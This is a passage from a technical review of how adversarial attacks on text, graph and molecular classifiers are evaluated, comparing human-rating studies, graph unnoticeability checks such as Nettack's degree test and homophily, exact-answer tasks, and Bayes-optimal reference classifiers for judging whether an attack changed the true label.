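Human readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label almost as often as they did untouched texts, and the difference was not statistically significant. But their average rating for how well the texts preserved meaning was about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". The gap between labels and meaning was even wider for the Kuleshov attack, which had one of the best results for labels but a poor one for meaning. Most of these texts are fair to use in a test of sentiment, but many are not fair in a test that requires the meaning to stay the same.

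Readers' labels for texts attacked with BAE and CLARE were little better than chance. Both attacks use a language model to choose words that fit the sentence, which may explain why readers also found these texts among the least suspicious.

### How many candidates AdvGLUE's annotators rejected

AdvGLUE is a benchmark of attacked texts that people have checked. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) state in the summary of *Adversarial GLUE* that around 90% of the attacked texts they generated changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. But automatic filters removed most of those texts before any annotator saw them.

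For attacks on individual words, Wang and colleagues generated each text against one of three models and discarded it if it didn't also fool the other two. They then discarded texts with more than 15% of their words changed. Neither filter assessed meaning. Five trained workers then labelled each remaining text, which was kept only if at least four chose the original label.

The published filter rates allow us to separate the two kinds of rejection. These are averages over five attacks:

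| Task | Removed automatically | Rejected by annotators, share of all candidates | Rejected by annotators, share of those they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 77.6% | 12.0% | 53% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 77.4% | 13.1% | 58% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 84.7% | 10.3% | 68% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 82.1% | 12.5% | 70% |
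| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (MNLI) | 80.8% | 13.6% | 71% |

Annotators rejected 53% to 71% of the candidates they saw, or 10% to 14% of all candidates. For film reviews, about two thirds of these rejections occurred because annotators did not agree on a label, and one third because the majority chose a different label. Changed labels were most common in the question-comparison task, affecting 31% of the texts annotators saw. The label in that task depends on exact meaning, so a loose synonym is more likely to change it than in a review.

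The 90% figure also hides large differences in quality between attacks. On film reviews, the overall filter rate was 90.6% for TextFooler and 90.0% for TextBugger, an attack that introduces typing errors. But annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler texts they saw and only 22% of the TextBugger texts. Readers can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be, but they can't work out the original word from a wrong synonym.

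### Why the figures clash

The studies agree better if we compare the raw ratings for one attack. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) adds a later measurement for TextFooler. Workers saw pairs of original and attacked texts with the changed words marked, and rated how close the two texts were, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). Film reviews averaged 2.94.

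The last column below converts each average to a scale from 0 for the worst possible answer to 100 for the best:

| Study | What readers saw | Average for TextFooler | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Both texts, changes highlighted | 3.28 out of 5 | 57 |
| Tonni and colleagues | Both texts, changes marked | 2.94, where 1 is best and 5 worst | 52 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Both texts | 2.47 out of 4 | 49 |
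| Hauser and colleagues | One swap in an 11-word window | 3.47 out of 7 | 41 |

The conversion is rough because "somehow" on one scale has no exact counterpart on another, but all four averages are near the middle. Hauser's average is the lowest, perhaps because readers who see only a short window focus on the changed word and miss the surrounding text, which might clarify the meaning.

The main figures differ so much because researchers processed these middling answers differently. Hauser and colleagues required every swap in a text to pass, which lowers the pass rate from 24% per swap to 4% per text. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted single answers to a question with two options, so a reader who guesses gives the original label half the time.

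AdvGLUE's rule of four votes out of five also makes a large difference. If each reader independently gives the original label with probability 0.7186, the average in Dyrmishi's study, the chance that at least four of five do so is:

0.7186⁵ + 5 × 0.7186⁴ × 0.2814 ≈ 57%

The rule would therefore reject 43% of texts when 28% of individual answers differ from the original label. In practice, readers probably disagree with the label on the same unclear texts, which would bring the rejection rate closer to 28%. The rule would also reject about 10% of untouched texts, if readers make errors on them at their usual rate.

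This doesn't explain everything. With TextFooler's 85.9% in place of the average, the same calculation predicts that 85% of its texts would pass, but only 37% of those that reached AdvGLUE's annotators did. The most likely cause is the requirement that a text fool three models. A text whose sentiment has changed tends to "fool" all three, because they correctly predict the new sentiment, so the filter raises the share of such texts among those the annotators see. This effect seems to outweigh AdvGLUE's limit of 15% changed words and its fairly strict word-similarity threshold for sentiment, both of which should have improved the texts.

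An evaluator who wants to know how many attack successes are genuine should therefore ask readers for the label, include untouched texts for comparison and sample from all successful attacks. Ratings of closeness in meaning don't measure whether the correct label has changed. Tonni and colleagues also collected these ratings for Trustpilot reviews, where the classifier they attacked predicted the reviewer's gender. Readers placed a quarter of those texts in the two most distant categories, although rewording a review can't change its author's gender.

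### More changed words, more suspicion

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether readers judged texts with more changed words less favorably. They grouped texts by the percentage of words changed, in steps of 5% up to 40%, and sampled from the groups as evenly as they could. They found no correlation between this percentage and whether readers gave the original label. Readers did find texts with more changes more suspicious, less clear and further from the original meaning.

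The way attacks stop can explain the missing correlation with labels. An attack ends when the classifier changes its answer, so if a text has only one changed word, that swap was strong enough to change the answer alone, such as "gripping" to "tiresome". A text with ten changes may combine ten weak swaps. Successful attacks that change few words can therefore make drastic changes. The finding shows that a low count of changed words is poor evidence that an attack preserved the label, though it doesn't show that a budget has no effect on labels in general.

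The correlations of suspicion and preserved meaning with the share of words changed may be partly due to the absence of two attacks, FGA and IGA, from the heavily changed texts. Both could change at most 20% of the words, so they supplied about 30% of the labelled texts up to that level and none above it. They also had the two best ratings for preserved meaning, and FGA's texts were the least suspicious of all.

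Participants could often tell which words an attack had changed. When told how many to look for, they identified 52% of the changed words. Random guessing would have identified somewhat under a quarter, given how much of each text the attacks had changed.

### How suspicious attacked texts look

Suspicion rates also need to be compared with the rate for untouched texts. Morris and colleagues asked workers to judge whether film reviews were real or computer-altered. The workers called 57% of the TextFooler texts altered, but also 18.6% of the originals. Morris and colleagues report the workers' accuracy, which was 69.2% on an even mix of both kinds, where guessing would give 50%. In their closeness study, Tonni and colleagues mistakenly cite 69.2% as the share of TextFooler texts that looked suspicious.

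Dyrmishi and colleagues found almost the same pattern with nine attacks. Tonni and colleagues found a much smaller effect in 3,715 ratings of film reviews, which ran from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Attacked texts averaged 2.42 and untouched ones 2.05, both on the human side of the scale.

| Study | Answers counted as suspicion | Untouched texts | Attacked texts |
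|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | "Computer-altered" | 18.6% | 57.0% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | "Computer-altered" | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Tonni and colleagues | Scores of 4 or 5 | 17% | 27% |
| Tonni and colleagues | Scores of 2 to 5 | 61% | 71% |

Tonni and colleagues consider the 27% implausibly low and suggest counting every score above 1 as suspicious, which brings the overall rate closer to Dyrmishi's. But this also includes 61% of untouched texts, three times the rate in the other studies. With either cut-off, the gap between attacked and untouched texts is 10 points, compared with nearly 40 in the two earlier studies, so changing the cut-off doesn't resolve the disagreement.

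Study design may explain part of the difference. Dyrmishi's participants had to judge each text's grammar and clarity before deciding whether a computer had altered it, which probably made them look for faults. Their sample also contained many texts with 30% or 40% of the words changed. Neither point explains the difference from Morris and colleagues, who used the same kind of reviews and also included TextFooler. However, a forced choice between two answers may bring out suspicions that a cautious reader would rate as a 2.

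In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that most of the texts were computer-altered. The average rose to 2.64 for attacked texts and 2.42 for untouched ones. The warning made workers more suspicious of both kinds of text and slightly worse at telling them apart.

The studies disagree on which attacks readers find most suspicious. Among the four attacks that Tonni and colleagues tested, BAE had the highest average suspicion and TextFooler one of the lowest, but Dyrmishi's participants suspected TextFooler more often than BAE. Individual readers also disagree. Three workers gave the same score to only 43 of 315 reviews, and agreement was no better in the later closeness study, where workers could see the original.

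Dyrmishi's participants were much more suspicious of attacked texts whose meaning they found unclear. They thought a computer had altered 87% of these, but only 26% of those they found very clear. Readers seem to have been less suspicious of texts with grammar errors. The paper reports that they suspected 44.6% of these, compared with 73.0% of texts without grammar errors.

That surprising result may be a coding mistake. The question was whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If "yes" answers were counted as errors, the two figures should be swapped, and readers were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect. This mistake would also explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest texts with errors (23.7%) when readers see them alone, but the most with added errors (55.4%) when readers also see the originals.

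Automatic measures of overlap with the original text barely predict readers' suspicion. Tonni and colleagues tried measures including BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and found correlations with suspicion of only about −0.06. Readers who see only the attacked text react to whatever looks odd in it.

One such oddity is a changed name, as when TextFooler replaced "china" with "porcelain" in a Trustpilot review about importing cables "from the us and china". In the closeness study, texts with altered names averaged 3.12 on the scale where 5 means very different, against 2.82 overall. Tonni and colleagues then forbade changed names, mismatched word forms and foreign words, and readers preferred the resulting texts. But these three faults together explained only about 0.4% of the variation in closeness scores, so readers object mostly to other things. The suspicion rates for word swaps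 also don't apply to passages that a language model has rewritten entirely, which may contain no single odd word to notice.

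## Checks on graph changes and labels that can be recomputed

People can judge an attacked review by reading it, but they can't spot one extra link in a drawing of a citation network as large as Cora, let alone tell whether a paper's field has changed. Researchers therefore use programs to check the changed graph. Most of these checks compare a statistic before and after the attack, which is a weak guide to the label. For a few tasks, a program can compute the correct label directly.

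### The two tests in Nettack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced the Nettack attack, which Ngo and colleagues later ran on Cora. They argue that a budget alone may not keep a changed graph realistic, so Nettack must also preserve two properties of the original graph.

One is the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one neighbour, two neighbours and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, meaning that the share of nodes with d neighbours is proportional to d^−α. Nettack estimates α like this:

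α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log(dᵢ / (d_min − ½))

The sum covers the n nodes with at least d_min neighbours. Nettack then fits one power law to the degrees of both graphs together and a separate one to each graph, and compares the fits:

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood of the separate fits − log-likelihood of the joint fit)

Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This looks very strict. The usual limit in such a significance test is 3.84, and two independent samples from the same power law would exceed 0.004 in 95% of cases. But a changed graph isn't an independent sample. It keeps nearly all of the original degrees, so Λ starts at zero and grows only as changes accumulate. (The likelihood formula in the paper also has a plus sign before the sum of log degrees, where a power law that falls with degree needs a minus. If the code has the same sign, the limit of 0.004 doesn't have its stated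 meaning.)

Both α and Λ depend only on the list of degrees, so two graphs with the same list always pass the test. In the five-paper graph, A links to B, B to C, and D to E. Replacing A's link to B with a link to D makes A a physics paper. B goes from two neighbours to one and D from one to two, so the list of degrees is 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 before and after, and Λ is exactly zero even though A's correct label has changed.

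The other test covers node features, which in citation networks are the words in a paper's abstract. Nettack may remove any word, but it may add a word only if that word has appeared with enough of the words already there. Imagine picking one of the abstract's words at random, then moving to a random word that has shared an abstract with it. The probability of arriving at word i is:

p(i) = (1/|S|) × Σ 1/dⱼ, over the words j in S that have appeared with i

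S is the set of words in the abstract, and dⱼ is the number of different words that have appeared with j. Nettack requires p(i) to exceed half its highest possible value. Suppose an abstract contains only two words, "gene", which has appeared with 4 other words, and "method", which has appeared with 100. The highest possible value is (1/4 + 1/100) / 2 = 0.13, so p(i) must exceed 0.065. A word that has appeared with "gene" but not "method" scores 0.125 and passes, while a word that has appeared with "method" but not "gene" scores 0.005 and fails.

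This test makes the added words less odd. Without it, the words Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david" and "efforts". With it, they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". However, the dataset also has a class for probabilistic models, and an abstract on neural networks that gains those three words may really look like a paper from that class. The test may therefore steer the attack towards words that change the true label.

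The tests hardly weakened the attack. Nettack, allowed two more flips than the target's degree, cut a standard graph network's accuracy on target nodes in Cora-ML from 90% to 1%, even after the network was retrained on the changed graph. Zügner and colleagues conclude that unnoticeable attacks are possible. But their budget is large enough to delete all of a node's links and add two new ones, and neither test checks the class of the new neighbours, so some of the successful attacks may have changed the node's true label.

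### Swapping edges without changing any degree

In the five-paper example, comparing B and D with the original would show that their degrees had changed. Gosch and colleagues describe a change that preserves every node's degree. It replaces two edges, i–j and u–v, with i–v and u–j, so each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another.

Suppose there are three biology papers in a chain, b1–b2–b3, and three physics papers in another, p1–p2–p3. Swapping the ends of b1–b2 and p1–p2, and then those of b2–b3 and p2–p3, gives:

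| | At the start | After one swap | After two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | b1–b2, b2–b3, p1–p2, p2–p3 | b1–p2, p1–b2, b2–b3, p2–p3 | b1–p2, p1–b2, b2–p3, p2–b3 |
| Degrees in each field | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Links within a field | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Papers with most neighbours in the other field | 0 | 2 | 6 |

If a paper's correct label is the original field of most of its neighbours, two swaps change the labels of all six papers. The new graph is still two separate chains of three papers, so no statistic that ignores the papers' content can distinguish it from the original.

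Repeating such swaps can turn a large network in which most links join papers of the same class into one in which most join papers of different classes. Only the budget limits this. Each swap takes four edge flips, so the 5% budget on Cora allows 65 swaps, which can change the neighbourhoods of 260 papers.

Degree assortativity, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a measure of how noticeable an attack is, has the same weakness. It is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. In the six-paper graph, every edge joins a node with one neighbour to a node with two, so the correlation is −1 throughout. In general, a swap leaves it unchanged if i has the same degree as u, and j the same as v. Gosch and colleagues point out that real graphs contain many such pairs of edges because most nodes have few neighbours.

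Assortativity can also change when the labels don't. Swapping the ends of two links between biology papers still leaves those papers linked to biology papers, but it can change assortativity if their degrees differ. Gosch and colleagues add that the attacks Li and colleagues studied were very effective but changed assortativity by a few percentage points at most, and by less than 1% on Cora. A small change in assortativity is therefore not evidence that the labels stayed the same.

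### Homophily and injected nodes

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to be alike, so measuring it requires looking at what the nodes contain. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define it with features because an attacker may not know all the labels. The homophily of node u is the cosine similarity between its features Xᵤ and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

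hᵤ = cos(Xᵤ, Σ Xⱼ / √(dⱼdᵤ)), over the neighbours j of u

If biology papers have the features (1, 0) and physics papers (0, 1), the first swap in the six-paper graph lowers the homophily of b1 from 1 to 0. A homophily check would detect that swap, which the degree tests miss.

Chen, Yang and colleagues developed the measure for attacks that inject new nodes. They prove that, against a simplified graph network with no defence, injection can do at least as much damage as edge changes without a larger budget. Wherever an edge attack would link node u to node v, an injection attack can add a node w between them and choose w's features to have the same effect on u. It can then adjust those features to do more damage.

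The further adjustment makes w less and less similar to u. A defender can therefore remove the injected links by deleting links between dissimilar nodes. Against this defence, injection did less damage than ordinary edge changes. An attack may thus succeed against an undefended network only because the network lacks a simple filter.

Chen, Yang and colleagues responded by limiting how far an attack may shift the distribution of homophily across the graph. Deleting every link that breaks this limit would remove all the injected links, so they instead added a reward for keeping each injected node similar to its neighbours. They treated an attack as approximately unnoticeable if it got past the defences. In tests with 38 defence models on six benchmarks, the revised attack got past the homophily filters and did more damage than earlier attacks.

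Homophily is a better check than degree, but it still doesn't determine the label. A physics paper about protein folding may have an abstract much like a biology paper's, and linking A to it would give A a physics neighbour but hardly change A's homophily. Gosch and colleagues make this argument informally for synthetic graphs whose classes have overlapping features. If the graph is large enough, an attacker can usually find enough such neighbours, and may need only one or two if the node has few links. Gosch and colleagues also note that ordinary edge changes barely alter the distribution of homophily, so a limit designed for injected nodes does little to restrict these changes.

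Some injection attacks pass the homophily check even when they are not constrained to. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the attacker could connect a graph only to real users from other graphs and could not invent their features. None of the changed test graphs had lower homophily than the lowest found in the training graphs, and for most models a larger budget raised overall homophily.

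### A small average change on graphs with text

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, attack graphs whose nodes carry text, such as paper titles. For each target paper, a language model picks a related neighbour to disconnect and an unrelated paper to connect. It then rewrites the target's title around a keyword from the unrelated paper. As evidence that the attack, BadGraph, is stealthy, they give a bound on the change in the graph's homophily H:

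|H(G′) − H(G)| ≤ C₁ × Δ_E + C₂ × L × τ

Δ_E is the share of edges changed, τ measures how much the text changed, and L is the most the text encoder can amplify that change. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the graph and on the similarity measure. If the attack changes few edges and little text, H can't change much.

The bound applies to the whole graph, but the attack harms classification of the targets. On a large network of arXiv papers, attacking 1,500 nodes changed 0.26% of the edges. Average similarity across edges fell from 0.8184 to 0.8181, while a language model's accuracy on the targets fell from 64.6% to 22.6%. One deletion and one addition per target make 3,000 changes, which at 0.26% of the edges implies a graph of about 1.15 million edges. Even if every target had exchanged a link of similarity 1 for one of similarity 0, the average would have fallen by only about 0.001.

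The correct labels may also have changed. The rewriting prompt instructs the language model to generate a new paper that fits the other paper's category. On Cora, rewriting the titles alone cut the accuracy of the classifier DeepSeek-V3 from 71.85% to 25.55%, while changing the links alone cut it only to 67.03%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from new titles written to suggest a different field. When the title is the only information a classifier has about a paper, it is reasonable to predict the field that the new title suggests.

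None of the checks on graph statistics guarantees that the label is unchanged:

| Check | What passing it shows | A label change that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Degree distribution | The overall spread of degrees is nearly the same | Replacing A's link to B with a link to D |
| Degree assortativity | The correlation between linked nodes' degrees is nearly the same | Swapping the ends of links from two fields |
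| Word co-occurrence | Added words have appeared with the abstract's other words | Adding "bayesian" and "inference" to a paper on neural networks |
| Homophily of each node | The node resembles its neighbours about as much as before | Linking a biology paper to a physics paper with a similar abstract |
| Average homophily | Linked nodes are about as similar across the whole graph | Rewriting the titles and links of a small share of nodes |

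The checks are still useful when a defender would run them, because the defender would catch an attack that fails them. They test whether someone would notice the change, so an evaluator needs other evidence about the label.

### Tasks with an exact answer

Such evidence can come from a reference classifier, for instance the best possible classifier for graphs from a known random process, or from a task whose answer a program can compute. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) built a task of the second kind in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. They generated 15,000 random graphs and trained a network to predict whether each had one, two or three connected components (separate pieces with no edges between them). A program can find the right answer by following the edges from node to node.

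The attacker could add or delete edges only if the number of components stayed the same, so the correct label never changed and every successful attack caused a real error. Adding an edge within a component meets this condition, but adding one between two components merges them. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the strongest attack reduced a network's accuracy from 97.9% to 42.5%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Random edits that met the same condition reduced it only to 85.7%.

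Because the labels are certain, the successful attacks also help to diagnose the network. In two examples, the attack added an edge between two nodes that were four steps apart in the same component. This can't change the number of components, but the network gave a wrong answer. The network passed information along edges for four rounds, which should have been enough for information from one node to reach the other, so Dai and colleagues infer that it had not learned to make good use of information from that distance.

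For citation networks they had no such program and had to rely on small changes, so they let the attacker delete only one edge within two steps of the target. Trying every possible deletion lowered accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 70.7%. Allowing two deletions would have lowered it much further, but they warn that papers have so few links that this could change the true label.

### One edge in a triangle-counting task

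When a program can recompute the answer, a test no longer has to exclude edits that change it. The robustness claim can compare the output with the new correct answer:

f(x′) = c(x′) for every x′ in B(x)

In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) use this approach for subgraph counting, in which a network has to count how often a small pattern occurs in a graph.

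Triangles, which are sets of three nodes all linked to each other, are one example. If five nodes have the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5, a program can count the common neighbours of each edge's two ends, which gives 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The sum of 6 includes every triangle three times, once per edge, so there are 6 / 3 = 2 triangles, 1–2–3 and 2–3–4.

If the attacker adds the edge 1–4, the correct count rises from 2 to 4, because nodes 1 and 4 have two common neighbours, 2 and 3, and the edge creates the triangles 1–2–4 and 1–3–4. A network that still outputs 2 satisfies the usual claim f(x′) = f(x) but is wrong. If the attacker adds 1–5 instead, the count stays at 2 because nodes 1 and 5 have no common neighbours, so a network that changes its answer is wrong.

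The program doesn't have to recount the whole graph after each edit. Only patterns that contain both ends of the changed edge can appear or disappear, and all of them lie close to that edge. If S is the part of the graph around the edge, then:

new count = old count + count in S after the edit − count in S before it

For the edge 1–4, S consists of nodes 1 to 4, which contain two triangles before the edit and four after it. The new count is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. This method updates the correct answer with little computation while an attack tries thousands of edits.

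Campi and colleagues ran attacks with three perturbation sets. One allows any edits within the budget, another requires the number of copies of the pattern to stay the same, and the strictest requires every original copy to survive and no new ones to appear. The last two differ because an edit can destroy one copy and create another, which leaves the count unchanged. Similarly, an edited review can keep its label even though it no longer means the same thing.

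They tested two networks, PPGN and I²-GNN. In theory, PPGN can count patterns of three nodes, and I²-GNN can also count patterns of four. An attack succeeded if the rounded count was right before the edits and wrong after them, and the error had more than doubled. The table summarises success over budgets from 1% to 25% of the average number of edges. A score of 1 means that every attack succeeded at every budget:

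| Pattern | Network | Any edits | Same count | Same copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | PPGN | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Triangle | I²-GNN | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of four nodes | PPGN | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ring of four nodes | I²-GNN | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Ring of four with one diagonal | PPGN | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Ring of four with one diagonal | I²-GNN | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

A label-preserving test can miss errors that occur when the correct answer changes, as the triangle results for I²-GNN show. No attack succeeded when the number of triangles had to stay the same, but some did when it could change, so the network sometimes failed to update its prediction correctly. For rings of four nodes, both networks made many errors even when every ring remained intact.

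### The same graph with different numbers

Renumbering the nodes is the one kind of edit that preserves the label in every task that depends only on the graph. Two graphs that differ only in their numbering are called isomorphic. Given the renumbering, a program can easily check the edit by applying the same reordering to the rows and columns of the original adjacency matrix and comparing the result with the changed matrix.

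A chain of three nodes shows why both the rows and the columns must be swapped. Its matrix has the rows 010, 101 and 010. Swapping only the first two rows gives 101, 010 and 010, which is a different graph in which nodes 1 and 2 link to themselves and node 1 links to node 3 without a link back. Swapping the first two columns as well gives 011, 100 and 100, which is the original chain with node 1 in the middle.

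This check would settle the doubt about the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, who describe their edits both as relabelling the nodes and as permuting the matrix's rows. The doubt also applies to their other two results, in which accuracy fell from 40.6% to 11.9% on an enzyme dataset and from 68.9% to 21.2% on NCI1, another biological graph dataset.

### Valid molecules with different properties

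Molecular graphs, whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds, fall between citation networks and counting tasks in how much a program can check. A program can reject many impossible edits, such as a fifth bond on a carbon atom, but it can't in general compute the property that the classifier predicts.

Two edge flips can turn one valid molecule into another with a different label. With hydrogen left out of the graph, ethanol is a chain of carbon, carbon and oxygen. Removing the bond between the carbons and joining the detached carbon to the oxygen gives dimethyl ether, after one hydrogen atom moves. The two molecules contain the same atoms, but ethanol boils at 78°C and dimethyl ether at −24°C, so a classifier that predicts whether a substance is liquid at room temperature should change its answer.

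Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, measured how many altered training molecules pass their validity check, ChemGuard. It accepts a molecule only if chemistry software can process its text description and the graph rebuilt from that text matches the submitted one. They tested four attacks designed for graphs in general on four datasets, and between 5% and 26% of the altered molecules passed. These shares often varied by more than ten percentage points between runs.

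These were backdoor attacks, which alter training data so that a particular fragment, the trigger, later makes the classifier output the attacker's chosen label. The failure rates are a poor guide to edits made at test time, even within the same study. On a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, 8% of one attack's training molecules passed ChemGuard. At least 54% must have passed at test time, because the attack succeeded on 54% of test molecules and a rejected molecule counted as a failed attack.

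Nguyen and colleagues also built an attack, ChemBack, whose altered molecules all pass the check. It attaches a fragment only where an atom can form another bond. On the BACE dataset, it succeeded on 98.9% of test molecules, while the older attacks succeeded on 13% to 27% once the check was in place.

ChemBack chooses fragments that make a molecule resemble real members of the target class. This helps the attack avoid detection, but it may also make the altered molecule more likely to have the target property, in which case the classifier's new answer would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that passing their checks does not guarantee biological equivalence. An evaluator would need a laboratory measurement, or a simulation accurate enough to replace one, to tell which of the attack's successes are classifier errors.

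## When a few edges change a node's most likely class

A program can recount the triangles in a graph after any edit, but it can't work out a paper's research field from a citation network. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues get around this with a reference classifier g, which stands in for the correct label. Let f be the network under test, v a node, G the original graph and G′ a changed graph that the budget allows. They call G′ adversarial only if three conditions hold:

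f(G)ᵥ = g(G)ᵥ (the network agrees with the reference on the original graph)

g(G′)ᵥ = g(G)ᵥ (the reference keeps its answer after the change)

f(G′)ᵥ ≠ g(G)ᵥ (the network does not)

The usual test lacks the second condition. In the five-paper graph, g can be the rule that A takes the field of most of its neighbours. This rule outputs physics on three of the 56 graphs, so with the second condition those three no longer count as successful attacks, and a classifier that follows the rule exactly passes the test.

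The idea comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), in which Suggala, Prasad and colleagues tried to explain why people seem to classify images both accurately and robustly, when earlier work had argued that no classifier can. They blame the usual definition of robustness, which counts a changed answer as a failure even if the correct label has changed too. They count it as a failure only if a reference, such as human vision, gives the original and altered images the same label. They prove that accuracy and robustness don't conflict under this definition if the reference is the best possible classifier. Gosch and colleagues prove the same for classifying a node newly added to a graph.

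*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a later paper outside graph research, also requires an adversarial perturbation to leave the true label unchanged. But it counts an input the classifier already gets wrong as having an adversarial perturbation of size zero, while Suggala and colleagues and Gosch and colleagues exclude such inputs as ordinary errors.

### A random graph whose best classifier is known

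To use the definition, an evaluator needs a g. Gosch and colleagues generate graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a random process simple enough that they can calculate the best possible classifier. The process adds nodes one at a time, in three steps:

1. It picks one of two classes for the node by a fair coin toss.
2. It draws the node's features from a bell curve centred on the mean of that class. The two class means are K standard deviations apart.
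3. It links the node to each earlier node with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't.

They set p to 0.63% and q to 0.15%. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, this gives the average node 3.18 neighbours from its own class and 0.74 from the other, almost exactly matching Cora's 3.16 and 0.74. They varied K from 0.1, where the features are nearly useless, to 5, where the features alone are almost sufficient, instead of fitting K to Cora.

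The reference is the Bayes classifier, which calculates each class's probability given the features, the edges and the other nodes' labels, and picks the more probable class. No classifier with the same information makes fewer errors on average. Even so, the Bayes classifier gets 91.7% of new nodes right at K = 1, not all of them.

### Adding up the evidence for a class

The Bayes decision is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the node's own class to that of the other class. The log-odds are positive when the node's own class is more likely. Contributions from independent pieces of evidence add up, and the sum starts at zero because both classes are equally common.

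For the features, only the position x along the line between the two class means matters. If we measure x in standard deviations from the midpoint, the means are at K/2 and −K/2, and the log-odds are:

(x + K/2)²/2 − (x − K/2)²/2 = Kx

A typical node lies at the mean of its own class, where x = K/2, so its features are worth K²/2. Individual nodes vary around this value with a standard deviation of K.

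An edge to a node of the same class is more probable by a factor of p/q = 4.2, which is worth log 4.2 ≈ 1.435. An edge to a node of the other class is worth the same amount with a minus sign. Missing edges carry a little evidence too, about 0.005 each, but these contributions nearly cancel when the classes are of similar size. Adding or removing an edge therefore changes the log-odds by 1.435 + 0.005 = 1.44, and the total is approximately:

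log-odds = Kx + 1.44 × (neighbours in own class − neighbours in other class)

Deleting a link to the node's own class lowers the total by 1.44, and so does adding a link to the other class. Gosch and colleagues prove that an attacker can use these two moves in any order to change the Bayes decision with the fewest flips.

Consider a typical node with three neighbours, all from its own class:

| K | Features | Edges | Total | Flips needed to change the most likely class |
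|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4 (3 give a tie) |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 4.32 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 4.32 | 8.82 | 7 |

A budget of the node's degree plus two allows five flips here, which is enough in the first two cases but not in the third. Many nodes need fewer flips. If one of the three neighbours belongs to the other class, the edges contribute only 1.44, and two flips are enough at K = 1.5. A node with K = 3 whose features are one standard deviation less typical of its class needs five flips instead of seven.

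The formula also helps identify edits that should not change the answer. Suppose an attacker links a biology paper to other biology papers whose abstracts read like physics. The reference is given the classes of those papers, so each new link raises the probability it assigns to biology. But a graph network that averages the neighbours' features may switch its prediction to physics, which would be a genuine error under the definition.

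### How many nodes a small budget can tip

Gosch and colleagues measured how often a budget is large enough to change the most likely class. For each K, they generated ten graphs and added a new node to each graph 1,000 times. They linked each new node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed, then checked whether the Bayes classifier changed its answer. The second column below shows how accurate the Bayes classifier is when it sees only the features:

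| K | Accuracy from features alone | One edge | Three edges | As many edges as the degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 6.8% | 38.2% | 49.1% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, the most likely class changes for 55.4% of nodes when the budget equals the node's degree, and for 99.4% when the budget is two edges larger. The log-odds explain this jump. If all of a node's neighbours share its class, adding an equal number of links to the other class brings the edges' contribution to zero, so the features decide. At K = 1, the features usually favour the node's own class. Two more links bring the edges' contribution to −2.88. The features contribute 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so they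 outweigh −2.88 for fewer than one node in a hundred.

The original Nettack experiments used a budget of "degree plus two", which is therefore a poor choice for graphs like these unless the features are very informative. A budget of one edge is much safer, but at K = 1 it still lets an attacker change the most likely class of about one node in eleven.

These percentages are shares of nodes, not of the changed graphs within the budget. The two can differ widely, as they do for the typical node at K = 1.5 with three neighbours. With a budget of five, nearly all the allowed graphs use all five flips, and nearly all of those flips are new links, about half of them to the other class. Four harmful links and one helpful one lower the total by only 4.32, which isn't enough to change the most likely class, so all five have to be harmful. This happens in about 1 graph in 32. Gosch and colleagues write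 in their summary that common budgets include "a large fraction" of graphs that change a node's class, but for this node the fraction is about 3%.

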